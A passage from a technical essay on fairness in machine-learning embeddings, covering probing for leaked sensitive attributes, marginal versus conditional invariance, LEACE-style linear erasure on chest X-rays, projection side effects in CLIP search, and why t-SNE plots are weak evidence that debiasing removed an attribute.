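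As before, a logistic regression on the two signs would fail, but in other cases a linear probe is enough. Let u be normal noise with standard deviation 10, and let v = u + A. A probe on v alone is right 54 percent of the time, but a linear probe on both can compute v − u, which is exactly A. The same could happen with two embeddings of the same photograph, which share much variation unrelated to gender. Subtracting one from the other may cancel the shared variation and expose a small difference that depends on gender.

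To test for this, researchers can join the embeddings of each input into one vector, standardise it, and train both linear and nonlinear probes with the usual split by person. The joint vector contains at least as much information as either part, but a probe on it may score lower because it has more inputs to overfit, so researchers should report the highest score among the separate and joint probes. It makes sense to first join the embeddings that one person or system could obtain for the same individual.

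Shkabrii and colleagues in effect ran a joint test by probing the full embedding, which consists of the Fair Space and the Sensitive Space. On CLIP features, a linear probe scored about 99 percent on the full embedding, no better than on the Sensitive Space alone. A joint test matters more when neither part appears to reveal the sensitive attribute on its own.

If the model computes all the embeddings from one shared encoder output Z, it is enough to show that Z is independent of the attribute. By the data processing argument, every combination of later embeddings is then independent of it too. This shortcut is normally unavailable in a split model, because Z has to carry the attribute to supply the sensitive branch.

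### User and item vectors in recommenders

Fairness work on recommenders often focuses on the user vector. In *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022) used a model that compresses a person's viewing or listening history into a vector and predicts from it what else the person will like. They trained the model against an adversary that tried to predict gender from the user vector, then froze the model and trained new attackers.

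The attackers' balanced accuracy fell from 70.7 to 57.2 percent for films and from 71.7 to 60.9 percent for music. In the film model, the training adversary's accuracy had come close to 50 percent, which again made the removal look more complete than it was. Recommendations became slightly worse, but an ordinary model trained for the same number of passes did about equally badly, so the loss seems to come mostly from the length of training.

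Ganhör and colleagues did not probe the item vectors. In a model of this kind, the output layer has a set of weights for each film or song, which works as that item's vector. A film's vector may reveal whether its audience is mostly male or female. Anyone who has the item vectors and a person's viewing or listening history can average the vectors of the items in that history to get a second user vector, which the debiasing may not have affected.

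Suppose one coordinate of each item's vector is +1 if men favour the item and −1 if women do. Suppose also that men choose a +1 item 60 percent of the time and women 40 percent, independently for each choice. After 25 choices, the sign of that coordinate's average over a person's chosen items identifies their gender 85 percent of the time. An attacker with enough labelled histories could learn the same pattern without the item vectors, but the vectors also cover items too rare to learn about one by one. A full test would therefore try to predict gender from the user vector, the averaged item vectors and the two together.

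### Image and text vectors, and bias on another attribute

CLIP places images and texts in the same space, so a search for "a photo of a nurse" returns the images whose vectors point in the most similar direction. *BendVLM* (Gerych, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes such searches more balanced by editing the text vector and leaving CLIP unchanged. The method first projects out gender directions, which it finds by comparing the query with versions such as "a photo of a male nurse". It then adjusts the vector to be equally similar to relevant images of men and women. The image vectors don't change, so a probe can recover gender from them as easily as before. The method can therefore balance search results, but it doesn't support a claim that the system no longer encodes gender.

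Their experiments also revealed a different effect, in which removing one attribute increases bias on another. They removed gender bias from searches for hair colours, then compared the racial mix of the retrieved photographs with that of the whole collection. They measured the difference using MaxSkew and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two mixes. MaxSkew is the logarithm of the ratio between the most over-represented group's share of the retrieved photographs and its share of the collection.

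| Method | MaxSkew for race | Divergence for race |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.606 | 0.155 |
| BendVLM | 0.837 | 0.193 |
| BendVLM without the projection step | 0.594 | 0.146 |
| BendVLM with only the projection step | 0.873 | 0.223 |

The published table must have its two column headings swapped, because the divergence is a weighted average of a set of logarithms and MaxSkew is the largest of them, so the divergence can't exceed MaxSkew. With the headings corrected, the most over-represented racial group appeared at roughly 1.8 times its share of the collection before gender debiasing and 2.3 times after it. The rise in divergence is less certain, because the margins of error slightly overlap. Race bias did not rise without the projection step, so Gerych and colleagues attribute the increase to the projection.

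Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, explain why this happens. CLIP searches compare the directions of vectors and ignore their lengths. Projection shortens a vector, so whatever is left accounts for a larger part of its direction. If v is the original vector and Pv is the part that the projection removes, any bias along directions perpendicular to the removed ones grows by a factor of

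‖v‖ / ‖v − Pv‖.

Suppose a query vector of length 1 has a component of 0.6 towards images of men, 0 towards images of women and 0.3 towards images of one racial group, and that these directions are perpendicular. Removing the gender component leaves a vector of length 0.8. Its similarity to the racial group rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, a 25 percent increase, even though the edit did not change the race component.

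Their alternative, WRING, rotates the vector instead of shortening it:

v − Pv + ‖Pv‖ w,

where w is a direction of length 1 that is equally similar to every group of the attribute. In the example, the gender components change from 0.6 and 0 to 0.42 and 0.42. The query now favours neither men nor women, its length is still 1, and its similarity to the racial group is still 0.3. When the directions for gender and race are not perpendicular, either method can change race bias in either direction.

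Projection and WRING were compared on FairFace, a collection of face photographs, with three versions of CLIP and three sets of search words. Each comparison removed either gender or race and measured the change in bias on the other. The average change was smaller with WRING in all 18 comparisons. For one version of CLIP and words about appearance, removing gender changed race bias by 0.0236 with projection and 0.0017 with WRING. Gender bias fell from 0.0835 to 0.0210 with projection and to 0.0235 with WRING. The changes in bias on the other attribute are absolute values, so they don't show how often that bias rose.

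Projection gives race more influence over which images come first in search results, but it can't make race more recoverable from a vector, because it adds no information. This side effect is not bias migration as defined here, because it concerns a second attribute and the ranking of results.

WRING does not reliably hide an attribute from a probe. Suppose we apply it to image vectors whose gender part has length 0.6 for men and 0.3 for women. The rotation points both groups' gender parts in the direction w but preserves their lengths, so a probe could still separate men from women perfectly. Projection would have removed the difference in length.

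## Checking for leakage within each outcome group

An embedding can have the same distribution in every group and still reveal the sensitive attribute to anyone who knows the outcome. Suppose two groups are equally large, the outcome Y is positive for 80 percent of group 1 and 20 percent of group 2, and the embedding is either 0 or 1. The table shows how many people have an embedding of 1.

| | Positive outcome | Negative outcome | Everyone |
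|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 62.5% | 0% | 50% |
| Group 2 | 100% | 37.5% | 50% |

Half of each group has a 1, so the embedding is marginally invariant and every probe on it scores at chance. But among people with a positive outcome, only members of group 1 have a 0, and among people with a negative outcome, only members of group 2 have a 1. Within either outcome, the embedding separates the groups with an AUROC of 0.69.

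To test for leakage within outcome groups, researchers can give the probe the true outcome as an extra input, or train one probe per outcome, and then compare only people with the same outcome. They should report the AUROC for each outcome separately, because the average can be low even if the probe does well in one group.

### What the outcome alone reveals

An embedding that predicts the outcome usually predicts the attribute too, because the two are associated. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* calls this imputation and derives how far it can go. Draw one person at random from each group, and guess that the one with the positive outcome belongs to group 1. The guess is right for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of pairs and wrong for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent. In the other 32 percent both people have the same outcome, which counts as half right. The AUROC is therefore

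0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80.

For outcome rates π₁ and π₂, the general formula is ½ + |π₁ − π₂|/2. This is the imputation ceiling, and no probe can exceed it if the embedding is conditionally invariant. Pairs with the same outcome are then a coin toss for any probe. If the probe's score ranks a positive person above a negative one with probability s, its AUROC is

0.32/2 + 0.64s + 0.04(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6s,

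which is at most 0.8. A probe that scores above 0.8 has therefore found leakage within an outcome group. A score below 0.8 doesn't rule it out, since the embedding in the table scores 0.5 overall and leaks anyway.

### The price of equal positive rates

If we use the number in the table as a prediction of the outcome, it is wrong for 30 percent of each group. No classifier that gives both groups the same rate of positive predictions can do better in both. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove this in general, and the argument is short. Let r be the share of each group that receives a positive prediction. In group 1, 80 percent of people have a positive outcome, so the classifier must be wrong about at least |0.8 − r| of them. In group 2 it must be wrong about at least |r − 0.2|. The two error rates therefore add up to at least

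|0.8 − r| + |r − 0.2| ≥ 0.6.

The classifier can split this error between the groups in different ways. With r = 0.8, it can classify group 1 perfectly and misclassify about 60 percent of group 2. Zhao and Gordon point out that the bound ignores group size, so the overall error can look small if the misclassified group is a small minority.

The bound does not apply to conditional invariance, which gives every classifier the same true positive rate t and false positive rate f in both groups. The rates of positive predictions are then 0.8t + 0.2f and 0.2t + 0.8f. They differ by 0.6(t − f), which is never more than the 0.6 difference in outcome rates, and a perfect classifier remains possible. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, prove both points and propose training with two adversaries, one for people with a positive outcome and one for people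 with a negative outcome.

An embedding that predicts the outcome cannot meet both requirements. Under conditional invariance, the share of people with embedding z is 0.8p(z | 1) + 0.2p(z | 0) in group 1 and 0.2p(z | 1) + 0.8p(z | 0) in group 2. The difference is

0.6 [p(z | 1) − p(z | 0)].

Marginal invariance requires this to be zero for every z, which means the embedding has the same distribution for both outcomes and contains no information about which one occurred.

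However, leakage within outcome groups doesn't require an association. In the earlier example of two random signs that reveal A only together, one sign could be the outcome and the other the embedding.

### Results on census records and X-rays

Parikh and colleagues compared the two requirements on five tabular datasets and on two diagnoses from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Their propositions assume that the classifier and its threshold use only Z. By the data processing argument, marginal invariance then implies demographic parity, meaning equal rates of positive predictions across groups. The same argument within each outcome shows that conditional invariance implies equalized odds, meaning equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The converses fail because groups whose embeddings are distributed differently can still have equal rates at one threshold.

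The researchers aligned the embeddings with Fair Normalizing Flows, which learns transformations to make the groups' distributions match, either overall or separately for each outcome. To widen the gap in outcomes between the groups, they removed half of the positive cases from the group with fewer. In the Dutch census data, where the outcome is a high-level occupation, this left positive rates of 20 percent for women and 62 percent for men. In Adult, a set of US census records where the outcome is an income above $50,000, the rates were 6 and 31 percent.

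The table gives averages over three seeds. The leakage columns show the highest AUROC for predicting sex among a logistic regression, boosted decision trees and three small neural networks.

| Dataset | Alignment | Task AUROC | Leakage overall | Leakage within outcomes | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Adult | Overall | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
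| Adult | Within outcomes | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | None | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch census | Overall | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dutch census | Within outcomes | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

On the Dutch data, overall alignment reduced overall leakage from 0.77 to 0.52, but leakage within outcomes rose from 0.77 to 0.79 and the equalized-odds gap grew from 0.05 to 0.31. Someone who tested only overall leakage would have missed both increases. Alignment within outcomes left more overall leakage than overall alignment did, but no more than the outcome itself explains. The probes scored 0.68 on the Dutch data and 0.62 on Adult, below the imputation ceilings of 0.71 and about 0.63 implied by the positive rates above.

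Not all the other datasets follow the Dutch pattern. Overall alignment also raised leakage within outcomes on Communities and Crime (0.66 to 0.73) and on Taiwanese credit records (0.62 to 0.69). But it lowered that leakage on Adult, on the criminal records of COMPAS (0.65 to 0.63), and on the X-rays (0.98 to about 0.64). The equalized-odds gap also shrank on COMPAS and the X-rays. These decreases are consistent with the theory, which requires some leakage within outcomes to remain in a useful, marginally invariant embedding but doesn't require it to increase. An ordinary X-ray embedding reveals sex so clearly that almost any serious removal will reduce leakage both overall and within outcomes.

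The Adult result also depends on the classifier's threshold. Parikh and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated positive from negative cases on validation data. At the common default of 0.5, overall alignment reduced the equalized-odds gap on Adult from 0.39 to 0.06, because the aligned model rarely predicted a high income for anyone. On the Dutch data the gap still grew, from 0.06 to 0.22.

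I put less weight on the figures for alignment within outcomes. A separate listing of individual seeds for the same condition gives leakage within outcomes on Adult between 0.78 and 0.83 and an equalized-odds gap between 0.41 and 0.48. These values cannot average to the 0.55 and 0.08 in the main results, and Parikh and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. For the Dutch data, the listing gives leakage of 0.61 or 0.62 and gaps of 0.06 or 0.07, so leakage still fell but the gap did not. The figures for overall alignment are consistent between the listing and the main results.

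Making an embedding conditionally invariant is also hard in practice. On the X-rays, the strongest alignment within outcomes still left leakage of about 0.6. Adversarial training did much worse, even in a version that takes the outcome into account. Probes could still predict sex within each outcome with an AUROC above 0.9.

### The same conflict in linear erasure

LEACE, the linear edit that gives every group the same average embedding, has a version of this problem. Code group 1 as A = 1 and group 2 as A = 0. Let q be the share of people with a positive outcome, and for each outcome y let c_y be the covariance of Z and A among people with that outcome, μ_y their average embedding and ρ_y the share of them who belong to group 1. The law of total covariance gives

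Cov(Z, A) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The first two terms are linear leakage within outcomes, and the third comes from the association between outcome and attribute. LEACE makes the left side zero. In the running example, the third term is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15 times μ₁ − μ₀. If the average embedding still differs between positive and negative cases, which a linear classifier for the outcome requires, the third term is nonzero, so c₀ and c₁ can't both be zero. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* uses this identity to prove that an embedding can't have linear guardedness both overall and within outcomes unless it loses its linear information about the outcome.

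The proof also shows that overall erasure gives people in group 1 lower scores, on average, than people in group 2 with the same outcome. Suppose a linear score is d higher on average for positive cases than for negative ones in both groups. The groups' overall averages can be equal only if group 2 averages 0.6d higher than group 1 within each outcome. A positive case from group 1 then scores on average only 0.4d above a negative case from group 2, and 64 percent of all comparisons between a positive and a negative case are between these two types of case. If the scores are normally distributed and d is two standard deviations, the AUROC for the outcome falls from 0.92 to 0.79.

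### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

The paper's main experiment, which is close to the running example, used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The researchers imagined that the hospital wanted to share embeddings for detecting a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88 percent of the images with a tube and 11 percent of those without, so the imputation ceiling is 0.89.

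After LEACE, the release would have passed two common checks. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit, as LEACE guarantees. The better of two attackers, a logistic regression and a neural network, scored 0.80 on new patients, less than the diagnosis alone would give. But an attacker who also knew the diagnosis reached an AUROC of 0.77 when predicting which patients with the same diagnosis had a tube.

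The researchers' alternative, task-conditional LEACE, removes only the leakage within outcomes. Let C be the matrix with columns c₀ and c₁, computed from the original embedding x, which has mean μ and covariance Σ. If the two columns point in different directions, the edit is

z = x − C(CᵀΣ⁻¹C)⁻¹CᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ).

This is the earlier LEACE formula with two directions instead of one. It makes both within-outcome covariances zero on the data used to fit it, and it has the smallest average squared change of any linear edit that does so. Fitting it requires data from people whose outcome and attribute are both known, but the hospital can then apply the same edit to every embedding without knowing either.

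The table compares the edits using embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. All figures are AUROCs on new patients.

| Measure | No edit | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, overall | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
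| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

Task-conditional LEACE would appear to leak more than LEACE in an overall test, although the two leak almost equally within diagnoses and task-conditional LEACE preserves far more of the linear classifier's accuracy. As the theory predicts, 73 percent of the accuracy that the linear classifier lost under LEACE came from comparisons between patients with and without a tube. Treated lungs became harder to detect than untreated ones. The choice of edit would make little difference to a recipient using a neural network.

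A third edit, post-hoc orthogonalization, increased the leakage. It subtracts the part of each embedding that a regression on the attribute predicts, which for one binary attribute is the group's average. In the running example, an embedding that is simply Y, coded as 1 or 0, is conditionally invariant. Subtracting the group averages, 0.8 and 0.2, gives group 1 the values 0.2 and −0.8 and group 2 the values 0.8 and −0.2. The averages are now equal, but every value identifies a group. On the RAD-DINO embeddings, this edit raised a neural network's AUROC for chest tubes within diagnoses from 0.88 to 0.94.

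### Limits of task-conditional LEACE

Task-conditional LEACE, like the standard version, protects only against linear probes, and a nonlinear attacker still scored 0.77 within diagnoses. Matching the groups' average scores within each outcome may not equalise error rates. When Parikh and colleagues penalised differences between these averages on the Dutch data, the differences vanished, but the equalized-odds gap stayed between 0.05 and 0.08.

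The edit also needs enough people in every combination of outcome and attribute. Only 170 X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung, and about 100 of them were available for each fit, while each embedding has 768 dimensions. Among patients without a collapsed lung, a logistic regression detected the tube better after task-conditional LEACE (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608). Its score fell to 0.502 when the researchers fitted the edit on the same embeddings they released, so the difficulty was estimating the direction from so few cases.

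The benefit depends on how closely the outcome and attribute are associated. The researchers repeated the comparison with four image models on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs. They used 85 pairs of labels, such as smiling and high cheekbones, treating one label as the task and the other as sensitive. In the most strongly associated third of pairs, task-conditional LEACE removed about two thirds of the linear classifier's loss on comparisons between groups. In the least associated third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes two directions instead of one. Over all pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

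The CelebA results are weaker evidence for testing within outcomes than the X-ray results are. After LEACE, the best attackers reached 0.86 to 0.90 within outcomes, but a neural network that wasn't given the outcome did about as well overall. A good nonlinear probe would therefore have detected most of this leakage without splitting the data by outcome.

### Choosing between marginal and conditional invariance

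Parikh and colleagues see no reason to prefer marginal invariance, except in special cases such as adapting a model to data without outcome labels. I think this is right when the recorded outcomes are accurate and the aim is equal error rates, but either condition can fail.

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) argues that the criterion corresponding to counterfactual fairness depends on why outcome and attribute are associated in the data. Counterfactual fairness requires that a prediction would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. In one example, a model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, but the data include only crimes that were reported and prosecuted. If race affects reporting and prosecution but not offending, a counterfactually fair predictor has to satisfy demographic parity,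 which marginal invariance ensures. Enforcing conditional invariance would mean treating the biased records as the truth. If the 80 and 20 percent in the running example came from unequal policing, some of the unavoidable "errors" would be cases where the prediction is right and the label is wrong.

Another of their examples supports conditional invariance. A hospital predicts disease from laboratory tests, but sick people and wealthier people are both more likely to be tested. Restricting the data to people with test results therefore creates an association between wealth and disease. Here, counterfactual fairness corresponds to equalized odds.

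The right independence condition also depends on the direction of causation. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) shows that when the outcome causes the input, as a disease causes signs in an X-ray, a counterfactually invariant prediction must be independent of the attribute given the outcome. When the input causes the outcome, and the outcome and attribute are associated through a common cause but not through selection, the prediction must be independent of the attribute overall. Enforcing the wrong condition can discard more information than necessary. Meeting the right one does not prove counterfactual invariance, because it constrains distributions, not how each person's prediction would change if their attribute were different.

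For privacy, the choice between conditional and marginal invariance depends on what recipients may learn. If they are meant to predict the outcome, they can already infer the attribute up to the imputation ceiling. Preventing linear probes from making that inference reduces accuracy and adds little protection, so conditional invariance is the natural target. If recipients must not learn the attribute even indirectly, marginal invariance is necessary, and the embedding can't predict the outcome well when the attribute and outcome are strongly associated.

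Marginal invariance has other costs besides the error bound:

- It may require treating similar people differently because of their group, which *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) notes is sometimes illegal.
- It distorts risk estimates. A model that gives both groups in the running example an average risk of 50 percent is 30 points too low for group 1 and 30 too high for group 2. On the Dutch data, overall alignment overestimated women's chances of a high-level occupation by 22 points on average, compared with 12 without alignment.
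- It can disappear when outcome rates change. If group 1's rate falls from 80 to 50 percent in the first table, only 31 percent of that group will have a 1, against 50 percent of group 2.

Conditional invariance survives a change in outcome rates as long as the distribution of inputs for people with a given outcome and group stays the same. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal outcome rates and tested them on data with very unequal ones. The conditionally aligned model's equalized-odds gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03, but its parity gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32.

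But conditional invariance can hide real differences between people with the same outcome. If patients in one group tend to have a more severe form of a disease, matching the groups' distributions forces some embeddings to represent different severities in different groups. Matching can also distort risk estimates, though it hardly changed them on the Dutch data.

Developers who only want equal rates of positive predictions may not need to change the embedding. On the Dutch data, Parikh and colleagues aligned only the model's final score and got a parity gap below 0.01 with a task AUROC of 0.81, compared with an AUROC of 0.71 when they aligned the whole embedding. Aligning only the score does not stop someone with the embedding from recovering the attribute.

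## Reading t-SNE plots of debiased embeddings

Papers on debiasing often include a plot of the embedding in which each dot is a person, coloured by the sensitive attribute. These plots are often made with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which places high-dimensional points on a plane while trying to keep near neighbours together. If the colours form separate regions before debiasing and mix afterwards, the authors may conclude that the attribute is gone. Mixed colours are poor evidence for that conclusion, although separate regions are good evidence that the attribute can be recovered from the embedding.

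### How t-SNE draws the picture

For each embedding xᵢ, t-SNE turns the distances to all the others into probabilities of picking each one as a neighbour:

p(j | i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²).

The width σᵢ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. The user chooses one number, the perplexity, and t-SNE adjusts each σᵢ until the entropy of that point's probabilities, in bits, equals the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. A point that spreads its probability evenly over 30 others has a perplexity of 30, so perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours that count. With n points, t-SNE then combines the two directions for each pair:

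pᵢⱼ = (p(j | i) + p(i | j)) / 2n.

If the points have positions yᵢ in the plane, their similarity there is

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹.

This similarity has a heavy tail, so it falls slowly with distance. A standard normal curve drops to 1.1 percent of its peak at a distance of 3, while 1/(1 + d²) doesn't drop to 1.1 percent until a distance of 9.4. Points that are moderately far apart in the embedding can therefore land very far apart in the plot. This makes room on a plane for data with many dimensions, but it also widens the gaps between clusters.

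Finally, t-SNE moves the points to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of similarities:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

It does this by gradient descent, which stops at a local minimum, so different starting positions can produce different pictures.

The divergence mainly penalises pulling neighbours apart. A pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.0001 adds 0.046 to the sum. A pair with the values reversed, meaning two distant points that the plot puts side by side, changes it by only −0.0005. The divergence penalises such a pair only because all the q values must add up to 1, so a high q for this pair leaves less for real neighbours.

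A t-SNE plot therefore keeps some of the information about which points are near each other and discards most of the rest. Because each σᵢ adapts to the local density, a dense cluster and a sparse one can look alike. Distances between clusters are also unreliable, and *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) repeats earlier warnings against reading them as distances in the original space.

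### Two papers that rely on mixed colours

Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye*, trained a network to estimate age from photographs of actors. The women in the training data tended to be younger than the men, so Alvi and colleagues also trained the network to make a gender classifier give equal probabilities to both genders. In t-SNE plots of the last hidden layer, men and women formed separate regions without this extra training but were mixed together when it was added. The paper describes the second plot as "demonstrating that this bias has been removed".

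The network's own age predictions cast doubt on this. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each age category. If the embedding were independent of gender, the predicted ages would have the same distribution for both, apart from sampling noise. The divergence between the two distributions fell from 0.049 to 0.027, so a little over half remained. In a separate experiment that also removed ancestral origin and head pose, Alvi and colleagues reported that a gender classifier's accuracy fell from 99 to 56 percent, where chance is 50. That result is much better evidence than the plot, and it suggests that most of the gender information had become hard to recover but some remained.

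The plot also covers only one layer. Alvi and colleagues froze the convolutional layers, which come before it, in every experiment, so gender was exactly as recoverable from those layers after the extra training as before.

A more recent example is *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which penalises differences between two groups' prediction distributions. It includes t-SNE plots of the last layer before the prediction for five datasets. Because the points are evenly dispersed, with no clear clusters of one colour, the paper concludes that "the embeddings are learned independently of the sensitive attribute". It reports no probe of these embeddings.

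The training gives little reason to expect the embedding to be independent of the sensitive attribute, because the penalty applies only to the prediction. The text describes the top row of plots as coloured by the sensitive attribute and the bottom row by the task label, but the caption gives the reverse. If the caption is right, the evenly mixed colours show the task labels, and the visible pattern in the other row shows the sensitive attribute.

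Unequal group sizes make such plots even harder to read. In one of the datasets, the larger racial group has 9.2 people for each person in the smaller one. If 10 percent of the dots in a plot are red, with red making up 5 percent of the left half and 15 percent of the right half, the red dots may look evenly scattered. Yet a probe given only the half each person was in would have an AUROC of 0.64.

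### How colours can mix while the attribute remains

Suppose an embedding has 1,001 coordinates. The first is the attribute A, which is +1 or −1, and the other 1,000 are standard normal noise. A probe that uses the first coordinate predicts A correctly every time. But the noise adds about 2,000 to the squared distance between two people, with a standard deviation of about 90, while being in different groups adds only 4. A person's nearest neighbours therefore come from the two groups in nearly equal numbers. Since t-SNE positions points based on those neighbours, it will mix the two groups in the plot.

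Even when the groups form clear clusters, a single extra point can hide them in a t-SNE plot. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, sampled 400 points from a mixture of two normal distributions in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE produced two clusters. When they added one point at the average of all the others, t-SNE produced a shapeless blob, although the extra point would make almost no difference to a probe. In so many dimensions, most points are closer to the centre than to each other, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the data and received much of the probability that t-SNE assigns to neighbours.

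They also prove an extreme version for a perplexity of 1. Two datasets, one with clear clusters and one with none, can have exactly the same set of possible t-SNE plots once the same point is added to both. Someone would normally have to place such a point on purpose, so it is a less likely cause of mixed colours than ordinary noise.

Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022), in *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, found the same mismatch in real embeddings. They trained small neural networks, called probes, on embeddings from language models such as BERT to classify sentences, for example as simple or complex, and compared the results with t-SNE plots. In some cases the classes formed no visible clusters, but the probe was highly accurate. They recommend always running a probe before looking for clusters in a plot.

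They also showed that the choice of points matters. One plot mixed ambiguous and unambiguous sentences, and a classifier was only 58 percent accurate. They then selected half of the sentences, favouring those close to an extreme example of their own class or far from an extreme example of the other, and ran t-SNE again. This time the classes formed visible clusters. Many published plots show only a sample of the data, so readers need to know whether it was drawn at random.

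### Plots and probes in deepfake detection

Deepfake detectors classify faces in images as real or AI-generated, and developers want them to make equally few errors for every demographic group. *Decoupling Bias, Aligning Distributions* (2025) includes t-SNE plots for an ordinary detector, where demographic groups are separate, and for the paper's own detector, where they are intermingled. The paper presents the intermingling as a sign of "a more fair representation".

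In October 2026, Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues published both plots and a probe for the same images in *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection*. They made the plots with UMAP, which, like t-SNE, tries to keep neighbours together. They compared their detector, IIL, with an ordinary one, EfficientNet-B4, and two earlier ones designed for fairness, DAG-FDD and PG-FDD. They reduced each detector's embeddings to 50 dimensions and trained a logistic regression to predict which of six gender and skin-tone groups each face belonged to. They also trained it to predict gender and skin tone separately.

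| Detector | Groups in the plot, as the paper describes them | Six groups | Skin tone | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | – | 17.0% | 33.9% | 50.7% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | In separate regions | 55.1% | 75.6% | 71.7% |
| DAG-FDD | In separate regions | 37.7% | 62.9% | 61.5% |
| IIL | More mixed than in the two above | 41.1% | 60.1% | 66.3% |
| PG-FDD | Closest together | 22.1% | 41.9% | 54.4% |

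The probe decoded the six groups and gender more accurately from IIL than from DAG-FDD, and skin tone slightly less accurately. The plots alone would suggest that IIL leaks less than DAG-FDD. The main text describes the six groups as "moderately harder" to decode from IIL, which contradicts its own figures of 41.1 percent for IIL and 37.7 percent for DAG-FDD.

Ezeakunne and colleagues warn that mixed colours in their plot don't mean that group identity is absent. They explain that their method would leave it in the embedding because the penalties act on the detector's output, to make it perform equally well across groups, and nothing in the training directly removes demographic information from the embedding. The plots and the probe results still match at the extremes, since PG-FDD looked the most mixed and also leaked the least.

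People are also unreliable at comparing such plots. *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) lists 45 articles that use t-SNE or UMAP to examine what a network has learned. The researchers showed colleagues plots of embeddings from four networks that classify handwritten digits. Three of the networks were more than 90 percent accurate and one was about 70 percent accurate. The colleagues identified the worst network about half the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

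### What separated colours can show

t-SNE can create the appearance of clusters in data that has almost none, but it never receives the sensitive attribute. If an embedding were independent of the attribute, the colours in its plot would be as random as shuffled labels, whatever shapes t-SNE drew. Colours that separate more than shuffled ones would are therefore evidence of leakage. The main caveat is that several photographs of one person tend to form a cluster of a single colour, so a plot of only a few people can look separated even if a probe would fail on anyone new.

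The plot doesn't show how strongly the embedding separates the groups. Bergam and colleagues measure this with the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

averaged over all points. It is near 1 for tight clusters that are far apart and near 0 for clusters that barely differ. They prove that for any clustered dataset and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is another dataset with ε times the silhouette score and exactly the same possible t-SNE plots, at every perplexity. A plot with a perfect score of 1 can therefore come from data with almost any positive score, however small.

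The reason is that t-SNE ignores any constant C added to all the squared distances:

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) · exp(−d² / 2σ²).

The first factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of p(j | i), so it cancels. Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 2 apart, which gives a silhouette score of 0.5. Adding 100 to every squared distance makes these distances 10.05 and 10.20. The score falls to 0.015, but the possible plots stay the same.

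A low silhouette score doesn't imply low leakage, either. We can add 100 to the squared distance between every pair of points by giving each point its own extra coordinate, equal to √50 for that point and 0 for all others. The original coordinates don't change, so a probe that uses only those can separate the groups as well as before.

Bergam and colleagues also prove that two datasets can have almost identical distances between points but completely different t-SNE plots. They took 200 points that were all nearly the same distance apart and produced very different plots by changing the squared distances by about 1 percent. They chose these changes deliberately, but distances in high-dimensional embeddings are often nearly equal too. A large difference between the plots before and after debiasing may therefore reflect only a small change in the embedding.

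### A plot that exposed a failed removal

t-SNE plots can still reveal bias that remains after debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg used them to illustrate that words with male and female associations still formed separate clusters in debiased word vectors.

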